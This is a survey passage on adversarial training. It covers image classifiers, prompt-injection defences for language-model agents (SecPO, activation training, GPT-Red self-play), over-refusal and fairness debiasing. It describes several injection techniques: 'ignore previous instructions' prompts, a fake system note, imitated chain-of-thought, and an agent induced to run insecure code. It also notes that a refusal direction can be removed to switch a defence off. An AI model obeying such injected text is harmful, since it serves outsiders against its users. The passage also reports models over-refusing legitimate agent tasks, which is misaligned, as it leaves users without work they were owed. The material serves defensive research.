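Classifiers can be trained on several kinds of attack at once, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting some conflict between robustness to different kinds of attack is unavoidable. The task with one strong and many weak features helps show why. A different attacker, who may change only one feature but by a large amount, can defeat a classifier that uses only the strong feature by flipping it. The same attacker can barely move the average of 10,000 weak features, so each classifier withstands the attack that defeats the other. In experiments on handwritten digits, networks trained against three kinds of pixel change at once reached a robust accuracy of only about 50%, partly because the training itself led to gradient masking.

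This conflict persists in newer methods. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100 against seven attacks: two that add pixel noise and five that change colours. The table shows accuracy under one attack of each type and the average over all seven.

| Method | Pixel noise (ε = 8/255) | Colour change | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
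| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Average loss over all attacks | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

Xie and colleagues explain the conflict through gradients. For a network to be unaffected by colour changes, its loss gradient must have no component in the colour directions. If the network must still separate the classes by the same margin, the gradient has to be larger in the remaining directions, which makes the network more vulnerable to pixel noise. Their method predicts which type of attack an image contains, then sends the image to a part of the network specialised for that type. The prediction relies on pixel noise being fine-grained and colour changes being smooth across the image. An attacker who knows about this sorting step can often cause it to choose the wrong type.

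The 31.9% average also overstates robustness, since a real attacker would choose whichever attack works. The share of images classified correctly under all seven attacks cannot exceed 13.6%, the accuracy under pixel noise alone.

Even changing the size of the budget can change how defences rank. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured robust accuracy across a range of budgets and found that the curves of different models cross. For attacks limited by total squared change, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking when the budget differed from the standard one. A model's rank at ε = 8/255 is therefore a poor guide to its rank at other budgets.

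### Robustness that was never there

Some of the apparent progress against adversarial examples came from gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can still find adversarial examples by running the real defence forwards and ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

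*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes this trick and two related problems. Some defences make random choices, which attackers counter by averaging many gradients. Others run so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous, and attackers respond by rewriting the problem in different variables. Of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018, seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, did not rely on masking and kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

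By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 published defences they attacked in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Most ended up no more robust than an undefended model. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known tools. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

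Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with a new defence were less robust than adversarial training alone, although several papers had claimed that such combinations were stronger than either part. If the added defence masks the gradient, the attack used in training stops finding real adversarial examples, and the network no longer learns from them.

They also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That now looks too strong, since AI agents designed attack algorithms in *Claudini*, although those were for language models. Standard tests of classifiers can also be improved. Scionis and colleagues assembled sets of attacks that matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences under the usual type of budget, so some published robustness figures are probably still a little high.

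### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that small changes fool ordinary networks because the networks learn patterns that do predict the label but that a small alteration can reverse. In a task with labels +1 and −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a network can learn a fragile pattern that people cannot see as readily as it learns an animal's tail or ear.

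They tested the idea by building two new training sets from CIFAR-10. For the first, they recorded an adversarially trained network's internal response to each training image. They then altered an unrelated image until it produced the same response, and gave it the original image's label. The resulting set keeps the patterns that the robust network uses and makes other patterns useless for predicting the label. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. They built the second set the same way from an ordinary network, and training on it gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

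For the second training set, the researchers altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A slightly altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". Almost every label looks wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images classified normal, correctly labelled photographs well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the other class.

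This is strong evidence that useful fragile features exist, and it explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same features. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that had doubted the results later replicated and extended them. But Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to have explained every adversarial example, and they cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran in which the alterations contain no useful features.

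Researchers also disagree about how real the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should remain useful under other ways of training, not only when a network learns to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has separate internal directions for, so the features overlap and interfere with one another.

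### The space of images that a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked at all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Most of these are not photographs. They sampled these images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence in a class such as "cat" passed 90%. With an ordinary network, the results still look like noise.

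They then estimated how many dimensions these images fill. One measure, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of their main directions of variation. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

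A set that spreads in nearly every direction comes close to almost every point in the space. Using a simplified model with ellipsoids, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072. The average squared distance between two random images is about 512. If the "cat" set comes this close to every image, a photograph of a dog will have a "cat" image nearby.

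This explanation predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets and random images should lie further from them. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour-based dimension of about 150, still far above the values for photographs. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the process that started from noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

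The correlation is informative because it could have failed to appear, and nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension. But it does not show that high dimension causes the vulnerability, since adversarial training might lower the dimension and improve robustness separately. The 90% threshold may also contribute to the correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test photographs they classify correctly, so only unusually extreme images exceed 90%, whereas an ordinary network is often that confident about a normal photograph. A better test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional sets and check whether they became more robust.

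The comparison with people is also less exact than it seems. The figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs, while the network's figure covers any image it accepts. People would recognise a cat in a drawing or a noisy photograph too, so they accept more images than that collection contains. The gap is so large that some of it would very likely remain in a fairer comparison, but nobody has sampled the images people would accept in the same way.

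Both explanations may be right, since fragile features account for what an attacker changes and the dimension accounts for how close the nearest misclassified input is.

### How far scale can go

If robustness needs more data, perhaps enough data and computing power would solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested this by adversarially training networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. The team fitted formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the training set. One of them is

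loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. B and E depend on image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E is a floor that scale cannot remove.

According to the formulas, the previous record model was too large for the number of images it had trained on. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, then scored about a point higher. Training with more computation produced the current record.

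Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90% as adversarial training is scaled up. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The plateau is a long extrapolation, since no network in the study came near 90%, and it depends on a formula that assumes error cannot fall below some minimum. A more efficient training method could also make the compute estimate outdated.

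The human comparison gives some independent support for the plateau. Three members of the team, along with GPT-4, classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the network. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human figure to 96.46%. The 90% figure is not a measurement of human robustness, because there were only three human judges, all from the same laboratory, and the attack targeted the network rather than people.

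Later results fit the forecast of slow progress but do not test the plateau. The scaling study's record still stands. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 networks, including one from the scaling study, and found that even the most robust accept far too wide a range of images. About 28% of the record model's failures under attack were on images judged invalid in the scaling study, so Salvatore and colleagues' claim that the alterations that fool networks do not fool people is not quite right for that model.

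## Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training has the same min-max aim for language models as for image classifiers, which is to find inputs on which the current model does badly and train on them. Most of the recent work concerns prompt injection, because developers now build language models into agents that read email, browse the web and run code for users. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in what it reads can send private files to a stranger.

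### Why text is harder than images

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker cannot change a token slightly, the way one can slightly brighten a pixel in an image. The gradient shows how the loss would change if the numbers that represent a token moved a little, but the new numbers would not represent any token. A text attack therefore has to try whole replacements, which is slow. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the fastest gradient-based attacks take about a minute per example on one graphics processor. At that rate, a single round of attacks on the 19,157 examples in its training set would take about 320 processor-hours.

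A perturbation budget like the one for images also makes little sense for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording may leave it unchanged. Threat models for prompt injection instead limit where the attacker can write, such as the body of one email, and how many attempts they get.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has worked. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a language model can follow an injected instruction in many different wordings. One benchmark, SEP, checks for a "witness" word that should appear only if the model followed the injection. Chen and colleagues found this unreliable because a witness word such as "cat" also appears inside "indicate". They instead asked three language models, three times each, whether the attack had worked, and counted it as successful only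 if all nine answers were yes. In 1,024 outputs that they read themselves, the witness word gave 67 false alarms and the nine-answer test made no errors. Mistakes by the judge matter even more during training, because the search for attacks may find ones that the judge wrongly counts as successful.

### Attacking prompts, embeddings or activations

The most direct approach trains on attacks written as ordinary text. An attacking language model writes a prompt, the model being trained responds, and a judge scores how close the response comes to the attack's goal. The attacking model uses the score to improve the prompt. After a set number of rounds, the training program updates the trained model's weights to make the right answer more likely on the best attack, and the search starts again on the updated model. The training is realistic because a real attacker could use these prompts, but finding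 each one takes many calls to large models.

Attacking the embeddings takes less computation. Embeddings are the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens before any other processing. These numbers can change by any amount, so the multi-step attack used on images works almost unchanged. The program uses it to find a small shift that makes a harmful answer more likely, then updates the weights so that the model answers safely despite the shift. Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024 as a defence against jailbreaks.

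Robustness to small embedding shifts may not carry over to real attacks. Shifted embeddings usually match no real text, and a prompt that an attacker has completely reworded may lie far outside the perturbation budget. Chen and colleagues tried embedding attacks when training against prompt injection and did not find them effective.

Latent adversarial training applies the shift deeper in the network, to the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. As before, the program searches for a small change that produces harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. This is meant to remove behaviours whose triggers are too rare for a text search to find. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that adversarial training can leave such hidden behaviour in place. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2025 that latent adversarial training made language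 models more robust to persistent harmful behaviours. But it is hard to tell whether any prompt would produce a given set of activations, so some of the training may defend against attacks that cannot happen.

### SecPO

SecPO trains on attacks written as text and corrects a flaw in the loss that earlier defences used. It assumes that the software around the model labels which text to trust. The user's request is trusted, while untrusted text, such as a stranger's email or an unknown web page, goes into a message with its own label. An attacker cannot change the label, but can write text that imitates the start of a new, trusted message. The model has to learn to take instructions only from the trusted text and to use the rest as information.

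Chen and colleagues started from Meta-SecAlign, which they describe as the best-defended existing model. Both methods train on pairs of good and bad answers, which nobody has to label by hand. To create each pair, a program takes a request and its accompanying data from a public collection, then inserts an instruction from another example into the data. The good answer is the undefended model's response to the request without the injection, and the bad answer is its response to the injected instruction alone.

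Meta-SecAlign uses a standard loss for such pairs, called direct preference optimization (DPO). Let g be the logarithm of the good answer's probability divided by the bad answer's, for the model in training. It is positive when the good answer is more likely. Let g₀ be the same quantity for the undefended model. Then

DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ g(injected) − g₀(injected) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1.

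Subtracting g₀ keeps the trained model close to the original, which normally protects its general abilities. But on injected inputs, the original model is likely to give the bad answer, so g₀ is often negative. The trained model can then reach a low loss by improving greatly on the original, even if it is still unsafe.

An ideal model would respond to an injected input exactly as the undefended model responds to the same input without the injection. No such model exists, but the program can still compute how it would respond to the training examples, because it inserted the injections itself and has kept the clean versions. SecPO therefore makes one change to the loss:

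SecPO loss = −log σ( β × [ g(injected) − g₀(clean) ] ).

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that g₀ is +40 on a clean input and −25 once the injection is added. The strength with which each loss pushes g upwards is proportional to σ(−β × [the difference in brackets]), which gives these values:

| g on the injected input | Push with DPO | Push with SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| −25 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.998 |
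| 0 (both answers equally likely) | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| +40 (same as on the clean input) | 0.0015 | 0.50 |

By the time the two answers are equally likely, DPO's push has fallen by about 85%, while SecPO's is almost as strong as at the start. The losses differ most for injections that strongly affect the undefended model, so SecPO concentrates on the most dangerous examples. In an experiment on identical data, the average log-probability of the bad answers fell to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO.

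The other change was to train on stronger attacks. For each example, one commercial language model writes eight versions of the injection, and the latest version of the model in training responds to all of them. Another commercial model scores the responses from 1 to 10, and the best injection becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the best injection found. In one case, the user had asked for a program to find prime numbers, and the search produced a fake system note requiring an anagram of "fire" as a final validation step.

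Running the searches for a whole batch at once made this practical. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 18 hours on 16 processors. Chen and colleagues then saved the attacks and reused them to train the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 in 7 hours on 8 processors.

They tested the models with three attack methods not used in training. Two make up to 800 attempts per case to find a successful injection, and the third trains a separate attacking model for each defended model and gives it ten attempts. The table shows attack success rates on SEP.

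| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Strong attacks with DPO | Strong attacks with SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evolutionary search | 100.0% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen, evolutionary search | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, tree search | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, trained attacker | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

On Llama, the stronger attacks account for most of the improvement under evolutionary search. On Qwen, the new loss contributes more, possibly because the saved attacks targeted a different model.

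The results also show that fixed tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Against Meta-SecAlign on Qwen, a fixed set of injections succeeded only 2.9% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences they tested.

SecPO training used only simple instruction-following examples, but the protection carried over to agents. On AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools such as email and banking, an attacker with 800 attempts per case succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the SecPO version of Qwen, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the undefended model. The 8.8% figure represents only seven of 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%, but even 17% would be far below the rates for the other two models.

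SecPO barely reduced the model's usefulness. Across nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics, the largest drop for Qwen was 0.9 points, on school mathematics problems, and several scores rose.

Many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment, and a project file said that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a piece of insecure code, which it did. In a larger test, agents still completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so the user might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

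### Activation consistency training

Chen and colleagues switched off the model's written reasoning in their main experiments. Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which makes training on whole answers compute-intensive and gives attackers more text to influence. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), Shah, Brinkmann and Angell avoid this extra computation by training the activations just before the reasoning begins.

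Their target resembles SecPO's, since the model should process an attacked prompt as the undefended model processes the clean one. The two prompts differ in content but end with the same few tokens, typically about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the response. The method compares the activations at these tokens:

loss = average over prompt pairs of Σ ‖h(attacked) − h₀(clean)‖²,

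where h stands for the activations of the model in training, h₀ for those of the undefended model, and the sum runs over every layer and every shared token. A similar term for ordinary prompts helps to preserve the model's other abilities. The clean activations can be computed once and stored, so the length of the reasoning adds nothing to the cost.

The method also works against jailbreaks. In this case, the clean prompt is a plainly worded harmful request, which the model refuses, and the attacked prompt is a disguised version of it. Training makes the model treat the disguised request like the plain one.

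Shah and colleagues compared activation training with training the model to reproduce its full clean response, using the same data and five reasoning models. Both methods worked well against fixed injections on three of the models. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fixed injections on one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after full-response training and 29.6% after activation training. When the researchers trained an attacker against each defended model, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%, respectively. Activation training was more robust to these adaptive attacks on four of the five models, although neither method made Gemma 4 robust.

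Activation training did better against jailbreaks, reducing the success rate of adaptive attacks to near zero on three models. It still worked when the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning in which it had already agreed to the harmful request. The training lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by a few points.

The program prepares the attacked prompts in advance and does not generate new ones as the model changes, so this is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Training therefore takes few resources, with only about 1,000 examples for prompt injection and 200 for jailbreaks. But the attacker in the adaptive injection test had only one goal, to make the model print a particular phrase, and still succeeded more than a third of the time on GPT-OSS-20B. There is better evidence for SecPO in agents and for activation training in models that reason at length.

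Shah and colleagues also found that the jailbreak defence depends largely on one direction in the activations. Adding that direction to an undefended model makes it refuse, and subtracting it from a defended model makes it comply again. Someone with a copy of the weights could therefore probably switch the defence off.

### Training deployed assistants

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini to resist prompt injection. The company used automated attackers to generate injections against the Gemini models and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on such attacks, alongside other defences. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that nobody can solve the problem once and then stop working on it.

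OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes automated attackers, trained by reinforcement learning, that looked for weaknesses in the company's web-browsing agent. OpenAI then trained a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains how the attacker works.

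GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train at the same time:

1. The program picks a task for an agent, a defending model, and a place where an outsider could write, such as an email or a web page. It also sets a goal for the attack, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, tries it on the defending model, reads the result and revises it, then submits a final version.
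3. The program gives GPT-Red no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider could not reach.
4. Otherwise, the program inserts the attack and lets the defending model continue with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defending model earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. The program updates both models.

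OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defending models because it often settled on a narrow type of attack when it faced only one. Early in training, GPT-Red mostly told models to ignore their previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate a model's chain of thought, so that the model treated GPT-Red's text as its own reasoning.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that, on one set of test scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also broke into a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

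OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The model resisted 95.9% of fake chain-of-thought attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which a user types into the conversation, but on just under 4% of injections hidden in outside material.

The most demanding tests used material that OpenAI had kept out of training, including all tasks in which an agent writes software and the half of GPT-Red's attacks that had worked most often. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks. Training therefore also protects against unfamiliar attacks, but much less reliably than against familiar ones.

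OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further progress with the same approach. The model resisted 99.79% of hidden injections, up from 96.23%, an eighteenfold reduction in failures. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

These figures are averages per attempt, and a determined attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 800 attempts about 81% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others, so the actual figure is probably lower. It could still be far above 0.21%, so the 0.21% average is not directly comparable with SecPO's 8.8% after 800 attempts.

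Anthropic's published results show that attacks succeed more often when attackers can make repeated attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives per-attempt success rates for attacks on web-browsing agents. Without additional safeguards, the rate was 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards, Opus 4.8's rate was 0.5%. VentureBeat also reports a different test from a February 2026 system card, in which the success rate without safeguards rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%.

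Outside tests are less favourable than OpenAI's own averages. Chen and colleagues ran 1,838 attacks on agents, and 20.8% succeeded against GPT-5.5, whose training had already included attacks from early versions of GPT-Red. The rate was 7.6% for the SecPO version of Qwen, but it ran in different agent software, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Newer OpenAI models would probably do better than GPT-5.5.

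### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate is a good result only if the model remains useful. Training can make models too cautious. A model may refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or an agent may ignore information it needs for its task when that information appears in untrusted text.

Agents cannot simply disregard untrusted text, as a shopping task used by Chen and colleagues shows. The user asks the agent to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and to buy another pair if the rating is below 4.0. The agent has to act on the rating even though it appears on an untrusted page. The SecPO version of Qwen handled this task correctly, and it completed 71.7% of tasks across the whole benchmark, the same share as the undefended model.

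On the same benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 completed only 70.0% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. After inspecting the results, Chen and colleagues concluded that excessive refusals explained much of Opus's low score. Opus is generally much more capable than Qwen3.6, so this caution may have lowered its score considerably, but the test does not show whether the caution comes from adversarial training or from other safety measures.

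The choice of loss function can reduce how much adversarial training harms a model's usefulness. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama on strong attacks, its score on a test of general instruction following fell from 24.0% to 19.4% with DPO, but only to 23.7% with the SecPO loss. OpenAI's self-play rewards the defending model for finishing the user's task, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely, so greater robustness does not always require more refusals.

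Defences that run alongside a finished model can have the same problem. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several such defences against jailbreaks and found that they could substantially increase refusals and delays, though the effects varied widely between models and attacks.

### What an impossibility proof rules out

Perhaps no amount of training could make a language model completely secure. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that every set of guardrails will let some harmful prompts through. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

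Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement with a proposed proof and accepts the statement only if the proof is valid. The statement is "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many of those prompts.

A program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then output x. The program consists of fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, so when n is large, the program is much shorter than n. If it produced x, it would be a short program that outputs x, which contradicts the statement the checker had just accepted. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof, even though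 the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

The proof does not support the conclusion about guardrails, because the unprovable statement is about program length, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that blocks every prompt lets no harmful prompt through, yet the theorem also applies to its checker. To show that every useful guardrail must fail, someone would have to prove that no program can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

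Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each one. Vassilev points out that there are far too many prompts for anyone to check them all, but this is only a practical obstacle.

Other impossibility results have similar limits. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed such theorems and concluded that those based on logical deduction rule out a 100% guarantee of security. They also found that some theorems do not apply widely because they are too specific or depend on unstated assumptions.

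Even if Vassilev's conclusion were correct, it would not establish how often attacks succeed or how much they cost. Adversarial training can make them succeed less often and cost more. SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack on Qwen in AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90. Vassilev also notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find the prompts that get through, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails to block them.

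## Training against a network that tries to recover protected information

In one kind of adversarial training, a second network observes a model's outputs or internal values and tries to infer protected information from them, such as a person's sex or whether that person's record was in the training data. The model learns to do its task and to prevent the second network from inferring this information. Unlike the attacker used when developers train a classifier or language model on attacks, the second network doesn't change the model's inputs.

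Deleting the protected attribute from the input is not enough, because other inputs are often correlated with it. In a small example from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), a model receives a group label r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u, which is one unit higher on average in group 1. Ordinary training produces a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would leave u, which still partly reveals the group. Training against a network that tries to recover r produces a score of about 0.6u − 0.6r plus a constant. This score reveals nothing about the group, because u − r has the same distribution in both groups, but the model can compute it only if r is an input.

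### The objective and the reversed gradient

A typical system has three parts. An encoder turns the input into a list of internal values, called features. A predictor uses the features for the task, and the opponent uses them to guess the protected information. The training program adjusts the opponent to minimise its own loss, and adjusts the encoder and predictor to minimise

task loss − λ × opponent's loss.

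The number λ sets how much task performance the model gives up to hide information. Training with λ = 0 is ordinary training.

Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced a simple way to make both adjustments at once in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). They placed a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the opponent. The layer passes features to the opponent unchanged on the forward pass, then multiplies the opponent's gradient by −λ on the backward pass before it reaches the encoder. The same update therefore makes the opponent better at guessing and the features less useful to it.

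Suppose raising one encoder weight increases the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the opponent's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the program raises the weight, which makes the prediction slightly worse. With λ = 0.2, the gradient is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so the program lowers the weight.

### What the opponent sees determines the kind of fairness

Zhang and colleagues connected the opponent to the model's prediction instead of its internal features. They showed that the opponent's inputs determine which definition of fairness the model learns to satisfy:

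- If the opponent sees only the prediction, the result is demographic parity, which means that the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group.
- If it also sees the true label, the result is equalised odds, which means that the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

The argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty written H. The lowest loss any opponent can reach is its remaining uncertainty about the group Z once it knows the prediction. If

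H(Z | prediction) = H(Z),

the prediction carries no information about the group, which is demographic parity. An opponent that also knows the true label may learn something about the group from the label alone, and the model cannot prevent that. The model can only avoid adding to it, so the condition becomes

H(Z | prediction, label) = H(Z | label),

which is equalised odds. The proof assumes that the opponent is as good as possible and that training settles down, and neither is certain in practice.

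They tested the method on Adult, a collection of US census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The opposing network received the prediction and the true label, and predicted the person's sex from them.

| | Ordinary training | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| False positive rate, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |
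| False negative rate, women | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| False negative rate, men | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The error rates for women and men became almost equal, but largely because the model made more mistakes. It missed 1,416 high-earning men, up from 1,194, and wrongly predicted a high income for 313 women, up from 120. The only large improvement was in false positives for men, which fell from 697 to 533.

The new model still does not satisfy demographic parity. From the published counts, it predicts a high income for 11.8% of women and 21.9% of men. This follows from the data, in which 10.9% of the women and 30.0% of the men really had high incomes. For each group,

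share predicted high = true positive rate × share truly high + false positive rate × share truly low.

If a model has the same true and false positive rates for two groups with different shares of high earners, its predicted shares must differ too. The only exception is a model whose true positive rate equals its false positive rate, which is no better than chance at identifying high earners. A developer therefore has to choose between equal rates and equal predicted shares whenever the groups' true shares differ.

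This method, called adversarial debiasing, is available in the AIF360 fairness toolkit, which *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes two simpler options, reweighting the data before training or applying a different decision threshold to each group afterwards. A third is to add a loss penalty that measures the gap between groups directly, without a second network.

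*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compared such penalties with adversarial debiasing on the Adult dataset. Adversarial debiasing was 81.6% accurate and left a demographic parity gap of 16.3 points, which varied by 7.5 points between runs. A penalty on the parity gap reduced it to 1.3 points and was 82.4% accurate, but left a gap of 20.2 points among people with the same true label. The paper's own penalty was 83.0% accurate and reduced both gaps to between 2 and 2.5 points.

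Researchers who propose a new method may tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025), adversarial debiasing came close to exact demographic parity on Adult and two other datasets, but correcting the outputs of a finished model was almost as accurate. For tables of personal records, the simpler methods are therefore the better place to start, particularly because adversarial debiasing is hard to train. Zhang and colleagues call it "touchy", and their Adult model kept drifting towards demographic parity until they gradually increased the opposing network's weight.

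### Features that work across data sources

The opponent can also guess where an example came from. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, used this to adapt a classifier to a new source of data for which they had examples but no labels. If the opponent cannot tell the sources apart, a predictor trained on the labelled source has a better chance of working on the new one. The method relies on an earlier theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out terms that shrink as the datasets grow, it states that

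error on new source ≤ error on labelled source + difference between sources + β,

where β is the combined error of the best single classifier for both sources. An opponent with error rate e gives an estimate of the difference, 2(1 − 2e), which is zero when the opponent does no better than guessing.

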